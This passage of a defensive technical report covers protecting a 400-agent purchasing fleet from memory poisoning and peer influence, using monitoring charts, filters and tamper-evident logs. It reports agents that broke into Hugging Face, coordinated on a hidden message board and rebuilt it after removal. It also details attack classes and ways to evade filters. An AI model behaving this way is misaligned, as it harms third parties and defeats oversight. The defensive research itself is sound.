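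A second experiment measured something closer to what operators care about. Three agents talked about numbers and then answered multiple-choice questions on common misconceptions. The researchers compared "deceitful" numbers, chosen because they lowered accuracy, with "truthful" numbers that raised it. On average, the first agent was 1.0 percentage point less accurate with the deceitful numbers than with the truthful ones, and the third agent was 0.4 points less accurate. The difference is statistically solid, but the conversation itself lowered accuracy far more. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral prompt, while the third agent scored 73.8% after the deceitful numbers and 74.2% after the truthful ones.

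In the tested attack, the attacker must control the first agent's system prompt, although Weckbecker and colleagues suspect that an injection would also work. The link between the number and the animal is specific to each model, so a fleet that runs on one model is more exposed than a mixed one. A filter that looks for the animal would find nothing, but the agents discussed the number openly. A purchasing agent that repeatedly expressed a liking for a three-digit number would look strange to anyone reading the logs. Nobody has tested whether a preference for a supplier spreads this way.

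### A minority that changes a convention

In a chain, each agent has one chance to influence the next, but agents in a fleet meet repeatedly, which can give a few stubborn ones more influence than their number suggests. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In each round, two agents from a group, typically of 24, each picked a name from a list and scored points if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the groups settled on one name without central coordination.

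The researchers then added agents committed to one different name. Once these agents reached a critical share of the group, the rest switched to their name. That share depended on the model and on which name the group had settled on, so no single percentage applies to every fleet. In a 2018 experiment with groups of 20 to 30 people, Centola and colleagues found that the switch came at about 25%, which would be 100 of the purchasing agents.

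The game is probably easier to tip than purchasing, because its players earn points only by agreeing and no name is better than another. A purchasing agent gains nothing by copying its colleagues' choice of supplier if the price is worse. The closest equivalent would be a choice where agents have little besides their colleagues' choices to guide them, such as which of two equally cheap suppliers to try first. If such a choice had a tipping point, K's share could stay nearly flat for months and then jump, so an operator couldn't safely predict it from the past trend.

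### Agents that converge without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker had steered them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to work independently but set up a hidden message board inside an internal package manager. They seem to have looked for other agents mostly after getting stuck on their own task. On the board they found methods that had worked for others, and some justified carrying on by reasoning that their peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the first board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set up another.

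Anderson gives a reason not to calculate a reproduction number from this. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so many of the 700 may have been inclined to cheat before they read anything. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with reduced refusals for cyber tasks, and it believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to one another. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote in late August.

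Anderson distinguishes between spread from one agent to another and cases where many agents react alike to something in their shared environment. The purchasing company would need to do the same. If 300 agents began to favour K, they might have persuaded each other or all read the same note. A shared note should affect all the teams reading it at about the same time, whereas persuasion should reach teams in an order that fits the message logs. This is an inference from how the two mechanisms work, and a slow change could make them harder to tell apart.

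Anderson also recommends that any monitoring model come from a different family than the agents' model. A monitor running on the same model as the purchasing agents might accept K's claims as readily as they do.

### Pooling decisions across 400 agents

Suppose each agent makes 50 purchasing decisions in a month, and K's share rises from 10% to 12%. One agent then places six orders with K instead of five. The standard error, which measures how much a share typically varies by chance, is

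√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points.

For one agent, the 2-point rise is about 0.5 standard errors, too small to detect however carefully someone reads that agent's orders. Pooling the 20,000 decisions made by all 400 agents lowers the standard error to about 0.21 points, so the same rise is about 9.4 standard errors, which chance would practically never produce.

This calculation assumes that every decision is independent. In practice an agent buys similar goods from month to month and consults its own notes, so its decisions resemble each other. If any two decisions by the same agent have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the pooled share grows by a factor of

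1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45.

The standard error grows by the square root of that, about 1.86, so the rise is 5.1 standard errors instead of 9.4, which is still a clear signal.

Correlation between different agents does much more harm. A price cut by one of K's competitors affects all 400 agents on the same day. If every pair of decisions in the fleet has a correlation of only 0.001, the variance grows by a factor of about 21, and the rise is then about 2.1 standard errors. Adding more agents would hardly help, because they would react to the same price cut.

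Pooling can also hide an attack on one kind of purchase. If only the 30 agents that buy fasteners shift from 10% to 12%, the share for the whole fleet rises by 0.15 points, or 0.7 standard errors if decisions are independent. Among those 30 agents alone, the shift is about 2.6 standard errors. The operator should therefore calculate shares for each product group as well as for the fleet.

### Control charts with fixed and adaptive baselines

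Manufacturers use control charts to detect when a process has changed. The operator measures the same quantity at regular intervals and calculates its mean and standard deviation over a reference period that seemed normal. The chart has upper and lower limits, often three standard deviations from the mean, and a value outside them triggers an alarm.

With the within-agent correlation of 0.05, the limits for K's monthly share would be about 8.8% and 11.2%. A share of 12% would usually trigger an alarm in the first month. An operator who wrongly assumed that decisions were independent would set the limits at 9.4% and 10.6% and get a false alarm about one month in nine, instead of one in 370. Estimating the limits from how much the share varied in past months is safer than using the formula.

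A chart of this kind is slow to detect small shifts. If K's share rose by one standard deviation, to 10.4%, and stayed there, the first alarm would take 44 months on average. A cumulative-sum chart adds up each month's excess over a small allowance, so small deviations in the same direction build up. With common settings (an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm when the total reaches five standard deviations), it would detect the same shift in about ten months. Weekly figures wouldn't necessarily speed up detection, because each would cover fewer decisions and so be noisier.

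Charting K's share works only if someone thought to track K. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a more general measure. They put the same questions to every agent at regular intervals, convert the answers into vectors, and calculate how far each agent's answers are from the other agents' answers and from its own earlier ones. They then reduce these distances to a single number for the whole system and plot it on a control chart. This could detect a change nobody had thought to look for, provided the questions relate to it, but the operator would still have to work out what had changed.

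The test used five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, which exchanged answers to 50 questions and saved what they learned. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, as prices do. Agents that didn't update their memories fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, roughly the level of guessing, so a fleet has to change its behaviour to stay useful.

That makes the choice of reference period difficult. Helm and colleagues tried a fixed baseline, with limits calculated once from an early stretch of the simulation, but the chart produced repeated false alarms as the agents went on learning. Most of these disappeared with an adaptive baseline, which recalculated the limits at every step from the most recent 200 steps. But hostile agents can influence an adaptive baseline because it comes from the agents' own recent behaviour.

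The purchasing company could reasonably keep both charts. The adaptive one would flag sudden changes, and the fixed one would show how far the fleet had moved since a date when someone had checked its purchases by hand. The operator will need to replace the fixed baseline from time to time, but should do so only after explaining the movement since the last one. Otherwise, an unexplained preference for K becomes part of what counts as normal.

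Helm and colleagues also ran simulations with up to 100,000 agents, but to save money they replaced the language model with a simple function in the large runs. They tested actual language-model agents only in small groups that answered factual questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on 400 buyers.

### A comparison group that doesn't use the shared inputs

A comparison group, like the one in a staged release, can distinguish the effect of a price change from that of an attack in the same month, which a historical baseline cannot do. Suppose 40 of the 400 agents do the same kinds of purchasing as the rest but don't read the shared memory store. If supplier K cuts its prices, both groups should buy more from K. If a poisoned note in the store favours K, only the other 360 agents should buy more.

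The smaller group makes the comparison noisier. With 50 independent decisions per agent, a rise from 10% to 12% among the 360 agents is about 2.8 standard errors. With the within-agent correlation of 0.05, it is only 1.5, which is easy to dismiss as chance. Comparing each agent with its own past helps because it removes lasting differences between agents, such as what they buy. If those differences account for the correlation, and each agent makes 200 decisions before the change and 200 after it, the rise is about four standard errors. At 50 decisions a month, this takes four months of records before the change and four months after.

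The comparison group can reveal only attacks that arrive through inputs it doesn't share with the rest of the fleet. Its 40 agents still read supplier pages, so an attack that works directly through K's page would affect both groups equally and leave no gap. The 40 must also not exchange messages with the other 360 agents, which could pass on what the poisoned note said. An operator with enough agents could run one group without the memory store and another without messages, which would help to show where a change came from. Neither Helm and colleagues nor any of the other studies here tested such groups, so this design rests on ordinary experimental logic.

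A gap between the groups also does not prove an attack. The store contains useful information, so agents that read it should sometimes buy differently. If several notes correctly record that K delivers two days faster than its competitors, the 360 agents should favour K. The operator has to check the notes those agents retrieved against the delivery records.

### False alarms from updates and prices

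A model update can change every agent's choices overnight. The comparison group therefore has to receive it on the same day as the other agents, or the operator will mistake the difference between two models for the effect of the memory store. Even then, a gap between the groups may open after the update because the new model follows stored notes more readily than the old one did. Although the update would be the immediate cause, investigating the gap might still reveal a poisoned note that the old model had mostly ignored.

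The operator can also use the past purchasing tasks from the instruction file reviews here, because their prices and specifications stay fixed. The operator runs them every week on isolated copies of the agents with the current memory store. If K wins more of these orders than it did a month ago, the market can't be the reason, though a new model or a revised instruction file could be. Rerunning the tasks with last month's model and file helps show whether either caused the increase. The tasks have to include close decisions, because a slight preference for K won't change the outcome where K costs 30% more.

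Charting many suppliers also causes false alarms. The operator doesn't know in advance which supplier an attacker will favour, so it might chart 200 of them. With limits at three standard deviations, chance alone would produce about one alarm every two months. Limits at four would reduce this to roughly one every six or seven years, and a shift of 5.1 standard deviations would still cross them in the first month about 86% of the time. The wider limits would detect smaller shifts more slowly, including the one among the 30 fastener buyers. For those shifts, it may be better to keep the limits at three and have someone read the orders behind each alarm before anyone restores the fleet.

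## Filtering what agents read and store

Control charts reveal an attack only after the agents have started buying differently. Filters are meant to stop the attacker's text earlier. An input filter checks content before it enters an agent's context, and a write filter checks a note before it is saved to memory.

Suppose Supplier K states in a quotation that it is the company's preferred supplier of fasteners. The input filter receives the quotation as it arrived, with its sender, formatting and any hidden text, but can't determine whether the agent will save anything from it. The write filter receives only the note the agent is about to save. It can compare the note with the rest of the store, but by then the agent has put K's claim into its own words. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that such a note is a genuine summary of what the agent read, so its content looks the same as a summary of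 honest material. The write filter therefore needs a label showing where the note's content came from to distinguish the two.

An operator can check notes again when an agent retrieves them. Unlike a write filter, this check can take the agent's current task into account.

### Stripping hidden text and markup

The simplest input filter keeps what a person would see on the page and drops everything else, such as white text on a white background or comments in a web page's code. It would have removed the hidden instructions in Måløy's Word documents if it had run before Copilot stripped the formatting, because hidden and visible words look the same after that.

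This filter doesn't have to judge what the text means, so it takes little compute and is hard to manipulate with wording. But Supplier K can get past it by making its claim in visible text.

### Classifiers and the six attacks in MPBench

A classifier reads the text and estimates whether it contains an injected instruction. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested four filters of this general kind on memory poisoning. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, covering work such as email, web browsing and running code. It includes six classes of attack:

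- Explicit command insertion tells the agent to remember something.
- Conditional command insertion plants an instruction that takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion.
- Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim until the agent treats it as important and keeps it when summarising a long session.
- Policy-conformant fact injection presents a false claim as the kind of fact the agent normally saves.
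- False precedent insertion supplies an invented record of a past success for the agent to copy.
- Skill-procedure insertion leads the agent through a task with a hostile step in it, so that the agent saves the whole procedure as a skill.

Dash and colleagues call the first three attacks strong-signal, because the text contains a pattern that a classifier could recognise. The other three are weak-signal attacks, which look like legitimate content.

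The attacks targeted OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent with long-term memory. In the table, "followed" is the share of stored cases in which the agent's response in a later session reflected the attacker's instruction.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
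| Salience-driven compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

Supplier K's claim is closest to a policy-conformant fact. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. An operator might therefore gain more from changing how an agent saves and loads memories than from adding a filter.

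The results of the four filters show why. These are their rates before any retraining.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

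DataFilter flagged harmless content more often than attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, did best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

These filters look for instructions to the agent, and a false fact or policy doesn't contain any. In one of the paper's examples, a network guide describes entering a password on the attacker's website as standard procedure. The same sentence with a different address could appear in a legitimate guide. Detecting the attack would require a list of the addresses the company really uses, which isn't in the text.

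Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining the filters on memory poisoning brought no meaningful improvement, which seems slightly too harsh. After retraining, PIGuard detected 46.66% of weak-signal attacks, up from 18.34%, although it also flagged 5.33% of harmless content, up from 0.33%. CommandSans flagged 8.67% of harmless content, far less than before. But every retrained filter still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

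The benchmark doesn't cover memory shared between users, so applying its rates to 400 agents with a common store is an inference. It also presents some of the attacks, including those in emails and web pages, as text already labelled untrusted, and real agents may not get those labels.

Rewording an attack can be enough to get it past a classifier. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked office assistants through emails and calendar invitations. They wrote each attack in two versions, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the versions that gave orders but only 6% of the others. DataFilter caught neither kind.

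### Limits on what agents may store

Since a filter can't reliably recognise a false fact, the operator can limit the kinds of fact agents may save. Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules on what an agent may store, which they call the simplest first line of defence. The purchasing agents could save prices, delivery dates and order results in fixed fields, and take the list of preferred suppliers only from a file that the purchasing department maintains. They would then have no field for K's claim to preferred status. They could still save a false delivery date, but the company can check that against its records.

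Many memory systems already save selectively, using a language model to extract and rewrite what seems important. Two unrelated papers from 2026, both called *MemPoison*, test how well measures applied when a memory is saved protect an agent. The first, *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* by Wang, Yang and colleagues, is about selective memory.

Researchers gave agents that answer personal, medical and financial questions a memory of 2,000 ordinary entries, then tried to add one poisoned entry through conversation. AgentPoison, an early attack described above, succeeded in 43–72% of test queries when the memory kept everything word for word. With Mem0, which stores only selected information, it succeeded in at most 2%, because the extraction step dropped, split or reworded the parts the attack depended on.

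Wang and colleagues designed an attack that defeated this protection. Its essential parts stay together and intact through extraction and rewriting, and it succeeded in 77–95% of queries across three selective systems. Having a second model paraphrase both the notes and the queries reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero, but the new attack still succeeded in 77–89% of cases.

Another filter rejects notes to which a language model assigns low probability. Its strictest setting cut the attack to 40%, but it also threw out useful notes, so the agent answered only 71% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 86% at the loosest setting.

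Which model decides what to save may matter more. In a test on Hermes, where one model both saves notes and answers questions, the planted text was harmful medical advice. Four of the seven models stored it every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 stored it in 20% of attempts and followed it in 12%. When a separate memory system did the saving and Claude only answered, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases. An operator could therefore use a cautious model to write to memory, even if cheaper models do the purchasing. However, a model that refuses to save harmful medical advice may still save a planted supplier preference.

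### Comparing a note with existing entries

A write filter can also check whether a new note contradicts what the store already holds. The second *MemPoison*, by Gao and colleagues, tests 12 defences, including such a consistency check, on 1,227 cases and ten models. The table shows how often agents gave the answer the attacker wanted for three kinds of poison: a single false record, several records that do harm only in combination, and a record that stays inactive until a certain situation arises.

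| Defence | Single record | Records in combination | Triggered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model as judge | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Prompt Guard classifier | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
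| Several defences combined | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check stopped most attacks that used a single record, which was often meant to replace something already in the store. It did much worse against attacks that combined several records, because it had to judge each record as it arrived, without seeing the later ones. Ranking records from less trusted sources lower in searches worked better against these combinations, probably because an agent needs to retrieve all the pieces together and the tests loaded only the three highest-ranked records. A purchasing agent that loads 20 records at a time would be more likely to retrieve the full set.

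*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares an agent's stored notes when it retrieves them. The program retrieves several notes related to the current task and has the model reason from each one separately. If one note leads to a conclusion too different from the others, the program leaves that note out. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and checks later plans against these lessons before the agent acts.

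For example, an agent buying fasteners might retrieve five notes, of which four point to the cheapest supplier and one to K. A-MemGuard would exclude the one about K. A write filter couldn't have done this, because it checks notes when they are stored, before it's clear which ones will be retrieved together.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced attack success by over 95% in several benchmarks. For indirect attacks, where the attacker leads the agent to save the bad record, the reduction was more than 60%. The second figure is more relevant to the purchasing fleet because Supplier K has no direct access to the store.

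A-MemGuard assumes that most of the notes are honest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival filter called SENTINEL, says A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with one another. In a fleet, it could fail without flooding. If four agents read K's page and each saves a note, the notes form a majority even though they all repeat one source. The honest note would then be the exception, and A-MemGuard might save that note's reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

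A-MemGuard's consensus check also needs more than one record. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check when there is only one, so the first note about a new supplier would go unchecked. Torres and colleagues consider the method inapplicable to memories that store plain facts, since these contain no reasoning to compare.

### Risk scores and quarantine

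A risk score combines several weak signs, such as who sent a message and whether it contains an instruction. Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, a defence that uses such a score, after testing their attack on five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, about 98% of the poisoned messages entered memory, and the agents acted on them in about 60% of cases.

AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness. The first asks a language model only whether a note will be useful. At the second level, the model gives the note four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

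usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The program saves the note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from an untrusted email gets a vulnerability of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the program rejects it.

But a fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is 0 whoever sent it. If the model takes K's claim for a fact and rates it essential (1) but not trustworthy (0), its usefulness is 0.6 and the program saves it. This case follows from the formula and wasn't tested, but the results of the tests at this level were also weak. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, 70–84% of the poisoned messages still entered memory.

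At the third level, a model applies a seven-point checklist and rejects any note that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first. This cut the share of poisoned messages stored to an average of 15% on three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. Torres and colleagues then added a check at retrieval, which drops notes that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With both checks, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three stronger models, and about 20% on Llama.

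The agents answered questions and carried out tasks based on a simulated working week, to test how much the defences interfered with useful work. With the memory system A-Mem, the strictest level and the retrieval check each lowered the score for how closely answers matched a reference by 0.01 to 0.04 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on most models. The agents chose the right tool about as often as before. Llama did worse because it rejected legitimate notes indiscriminately, even at the first level.

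These losses are small, but one simulated week doesn't show what a fleet would lose after a year of rejected notes. The extra model calls also take time and money. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, so an operator should recalibrate them on the fleet's own notes.

AM-Sentry either saves a note or rejects it. An operator could instead quarantine doubtful notes in a separate store that agents can't search until someone has reviewed them. This preserves evidence of an attack and lets the operator release legitimate notes later. But the delay may make some notes worthless, such as a two-day-old warning that a supplier has run out of stock.

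### Why most alarms are false

How much an operator has to review depends mainly on how rare attacks are. Suppose the 400 agents propose 10,000 notes, of which 10 are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile notes but wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It catches 9 of the hostile notes and misses one, and it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 honest notes. The operator gets about 209 alarms, of which roughly one in 23 is real.

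At three minutes per flagged note, the review takes more than ten hours. A reviewer who has just released 22 honest notes in a row may not look carefully at the next one. Deleting all flagged notes automatically would save that time, but it would delete about 200 honest notes along with nine hostile ones.

Even if the filter caught all ten attacks, it would still raise about 200 false alarms. Flagging 0.1% of honest notes instead of 2% would reduce that to about ten false alarms.

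At PromptArmor's MPBench rates, the operator would get about 107 alarms and catch seven of the ten hostile notes. PIGuard would raise about 37 alarms but catch only four. If all ten were weak-signal attacks, PromptArmor would catch about four and PIGuard about two. These figures assume that rates measured on incoming content also apply to notes.

In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das argue that existing defences don't guarantee a limit on false alarms that still holds when the model changes. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again after every model update. Deshmukh and Das also argue that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, which content filters ignore. In the purchasing fleet, one sign might be a dozen notes praising K that different agents saved within an hour of reading the same page. A reviewer could handle these notes as one case.

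### Asking a person to confirm

People can't approve every note in a fleet that writes thousands, so the operator has to choose which ones need approval. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one possible approach, PerMIT, which requests confirmation of an exact value for use with a particular tool. In purchasing, someone could approve a specific bank account for payments to K without authorising any other account or use.

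MAPLE-Guard adds a check when a private note moves into shared memory. An agent could then keep its own working notes without review, and a person would review only the notes that the other 399 agents might read. A false note could still mislead the agent that wrote it, but it would take longer to reach the rest of the fleet.

The user's confirmation has to be for a specific note. An ordinary reply from the user triggers MPBench's conditional attacks, which agents stored in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on Hermes. A "yes" typed into the conversation is therefore poor evidence that someone approved a note. It would be safer for the program to show the exact note and its source in a separate window, outside the agent's control.

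### Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry only on attackers who didn't know about it, and they acknowledge that an informed attacker might get around it. Tailoring an attack to its target can make it much more effective. Against Mem0, AgentPoison, which wasn't designed for selective memory, succeeded in at most 2% of queries, while an attack that Wang and colleagues designed for selective memory succeeded in 91–95%. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues also made their poison more effective by tailoring it to the memory system.

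In a realistic test, the attacker has the filter's rules, model and thresholds. The attacker revises the text after each rejection, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did when searching for texts that could get past their written warning. Repeated attempts help even a weak attacker. If a filter blocks 90% of wordings and each attempt is independent, it has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of blocking 20 in a row.

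After this search, the tester freezes the filter and the attack method and runs them on new purchasing tasks. The test has to continue until an agent retrieves the note and chooses a supplier, because text that the attacker has toned down to pass the filter may no longer affect that choice.

A report on a filter test should say what the attacker knew and how many attempts the tester allowed. It should also give the success rate for each kind of attack, since an average over MPBench's six classes would hide the filter's weakness against plausible facts. The number of trials matters too, because a filter that flags none of 300 honest notes could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1%, or about 100 false alarms in every 10,000 honest notes.

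The report also has to show how well the agents still perform tasks that depend on newly saved information. Gao and colleagues show why with a control that rejects every note. Only 3.7% of attacks succeeded against it, fewer than against any real defence. But when a task required a legitimate update, the agents answered correctly only 2.2% of the time.

Gao and colleagues' main results don't fully measure how much agents lose when filters reject honest notes. Agents with most of the defences answered about 93% of ordinary questions correctly, almost as many as agents with none, but the consistency check let the background information for those questions into memory without examining it. The researchers had also set the adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of clean memories, and a filter at that rate would reject about 1,500 of every 10,000 honest notes.

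## Making memory tamper-evident

A write filter can't detect when someone with database access edits a saved entry or adds one that bypasses the filter. Tamper-evident memory adds a cryptographic check that the program runs whenever it loads an entry. The program can then reject any entry that fails, though the check doesn't prevent the tampering itself.

### Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

The hashes that pin a package to its exact contents can also reveal changes to notes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. If someone changes "late" to "early" in the note "Supplier K delivered four days late", the note no longer matches the hash the program recorded.

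Storing a plain hash beside each note gives little protection, because an attacker who edits the note can compute a new hash and replace the old one. A keyed hash, usually HMAC, combines the text with a secret key to produce a tag. Without the key, the attacker can't compute a valid tag for the altered note. But checking a tag requires the same key as creating one, so every program that can check notes can also forge them.

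With a digital signature, the writer signs with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with a matching public key that can't create new signatures. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) presents one scheme for logs that only holders of a secret can check and another for logs that anyone can check. Both are forward-secure, meaning that the secret key changes over time and the program erases old versions, so a thief who steals today's key can't use it to forge yesterday's entries.

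### A chain of five entries

Separate tags protect each entry but not the collection. An attacker can delete an entry together with its tag, and everything left still passes. A hash chain prevents most such deletions by including the previous tag in each new one. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, use this formula for an agent's memory log:

hⱼ = HMACₖ(j ‖ eⱼ ‖ hⱼ₋₁)

Here eⱼ is entry number j, hⱼ is its tag, k is the secret key and ‖ means joining the parts together. Suppose the purchasing agents' store contains five entries:

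1. Supplier K quoted €42 for 1,000 bolts.
2. Supplier M quoted €45.
3. K delivered four days late.
4. M delivered on time.
5. The purchasing department suspended K.

An attacker without the key changes entry 3 to say that K delivered on time. The program recomputes the tags from the beginning. Tags 1 and 2 match, but tag 3 doesn't. Tags 4 and 5 don't match either, because each tag depends on the one before it. Entries 4 and 5 may still be genuine, but the operator has to confirm that separately. If the chain had used plain hashes, the attacker could have recomputed the last three hashes and left no mismatch.

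Deleting entry 5 is easier because the four remaining entries are the same chain that existed before the department suspended K, and all their tags are valid. The program can detect the deletion only if it has a record that a fifth entry existed. The operator can create that record by copying the latest tag and the number of entries to a machine that nobody with access to the store can change.

Wu and colleagues' log has periodic checkpoints that authenticate the chain together with its length, so a shortened log fails the check. Their proof assumes that nobody can remove checkpoints. If the checkpoints were in the same database as the log, an attacker might delete the end of both. Anything written since the last checkpoint is also unprotected against deletion, so with hourly checkpoints an attacker could remove up to an hour of notes.

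In the experiments, attacks aimed at the memory succeeded in 96% of 200 episodes without this guard and in none with it. The guard also restricts who can raise an entry's trust level and which entries return to the agent's context, so the improvement isn't due to the chain alone.

Checking that an old entry belongs to a chain is slow when the store is large, because the program must work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this check faster. The program hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The program can show that an entry belongs to the tree using only one neighbouring hash from each level, or about 20 for a million entries. The operator still has to keep the latest root outside the store.

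The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Merkle audit tree" that records an agent's every thought, action and observation. But its formula hashes the previous root with the newest record, which produces a chain and loses the advantage of a tree.

Other systems merge all the tags into a single value to speed up verification. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) list coarse detection as a weakness of this approach. An operator with 50,000 notes might learn that somebody had changed the store but not which note they had changed.

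### Old entries with valid tags

In a replay, an attacker presents a genuine old entry as current. Suppose the purchasing department gave K preferred status in 2024 and withdrew it in 2025. If an attacker then adds a copy of the 2024 note, its tag is still valid because the text is unchanged.

A chain exposes the copied entry if the tag covers the entry's position. A timestamp inside the tag helps only if the program also has a rule about age. That rule can't reject all old entries, because a delivery record from 2024 may still be useful. For a supplier's status, the program could accept only the latest entry, and for a price it could set an expiry date.

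None of these tags can detect the rollback attack described above, in which the attacker restores the whole store to an earlier state. The old store was a valid chain when the program wrote it, so the operator can detect the rollback only by comparing the store with a newer value kept elsewhere.

### Keys for 400 agents

If the whole fleet shares one HMAC key, an attacker who compromises any agent that holds it can forge notes in the name of all the others. The operator then has to replace the key everywhere and can't use the tags to tell forged notes from genuine ones.

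A central service could hold the key and tag notes for agents that log in. The agents then can't forge tags, and the service can record who submitted each note. But an attacker who takes over the service can forge both the tags and the records.

Separate signing keys let the operator revoke one writer's key and leave the other 399 writers working. This helps only if the keys are also stored separately, because an attacker who breaks into a server holding all 400 private keys gets them all.

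After revoking a key, the operator also has to decide what to do with notes the agent has already signed. Suppose someone steals an agent's key on 10 May and the operator finds out on 20 May. The operator wants to keep the notes from before the theft, but the thief can put any date on a forgery. A chain helps if the operator copied its latest value to another machine every hour, because those copies show which notes already existed on 10 May.

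### SMSR and writers who can sign

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, combines tags with a second defence against attackers whose notes carry valid tags. A trusted server holds one key K and tags each note as an agent saves it:

τᵢ = HMAC_K(contentᵢ ‖ session IDᵢ ‖ timestampᵢ)

When an agent searches its memory, the program considers only notes with a valid tag. The proof covers an attacker who can add entries to the database but doesn't know the key and can't change or delete existing entries. Such an attacker has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag for a forged entry. The formula by itself wouldn't stop someone from adding an exact copy of an old entry.

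Sharma tested this on an agent that answered employees' questions about company policy, in 15 scenarios. False policies inserted directly into the database succeeded in 93–100% of cases without a defence, and in none with tags. A filter that looked for suspicious words and unusual text missed every false policy written to get past it.

The tags gave no protection when the attacker was a legitimate user whose notes the server tagged, and these attacks still succeeded in 93–100% of cases. SMSR's second part, smoothed retrieval, is meant to stop them. The program finds the 20 most relevant notes, draws five at random, and has the agent answer from those. It does this five times. Another model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides which answer the program returns.

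If one of the 20 notes is poisoned, a random draw of five includes it 25% of the time. In the worst case, every draw that includes it produces a malicious answer. The chance of at least three malicious answers out of five is then

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

The measured rate was 8.0% over 450 trials. In a more realistic test, an attacker used the agent normally until the agent itself saved the false policy. Smoothed retrieval reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

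The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned notes grows. With three poisoned notes among 20, the worst-case chance is 68%. In a smaller store of 10 honest notes and three poisoned ones, the attack succeeded in at least 92.7% of trials. In the purchasing fleet, four agents that read K's page could each save a note about it. By the same formula, four poisoned notes among 20 would raise the worst-case chance to about 86%.

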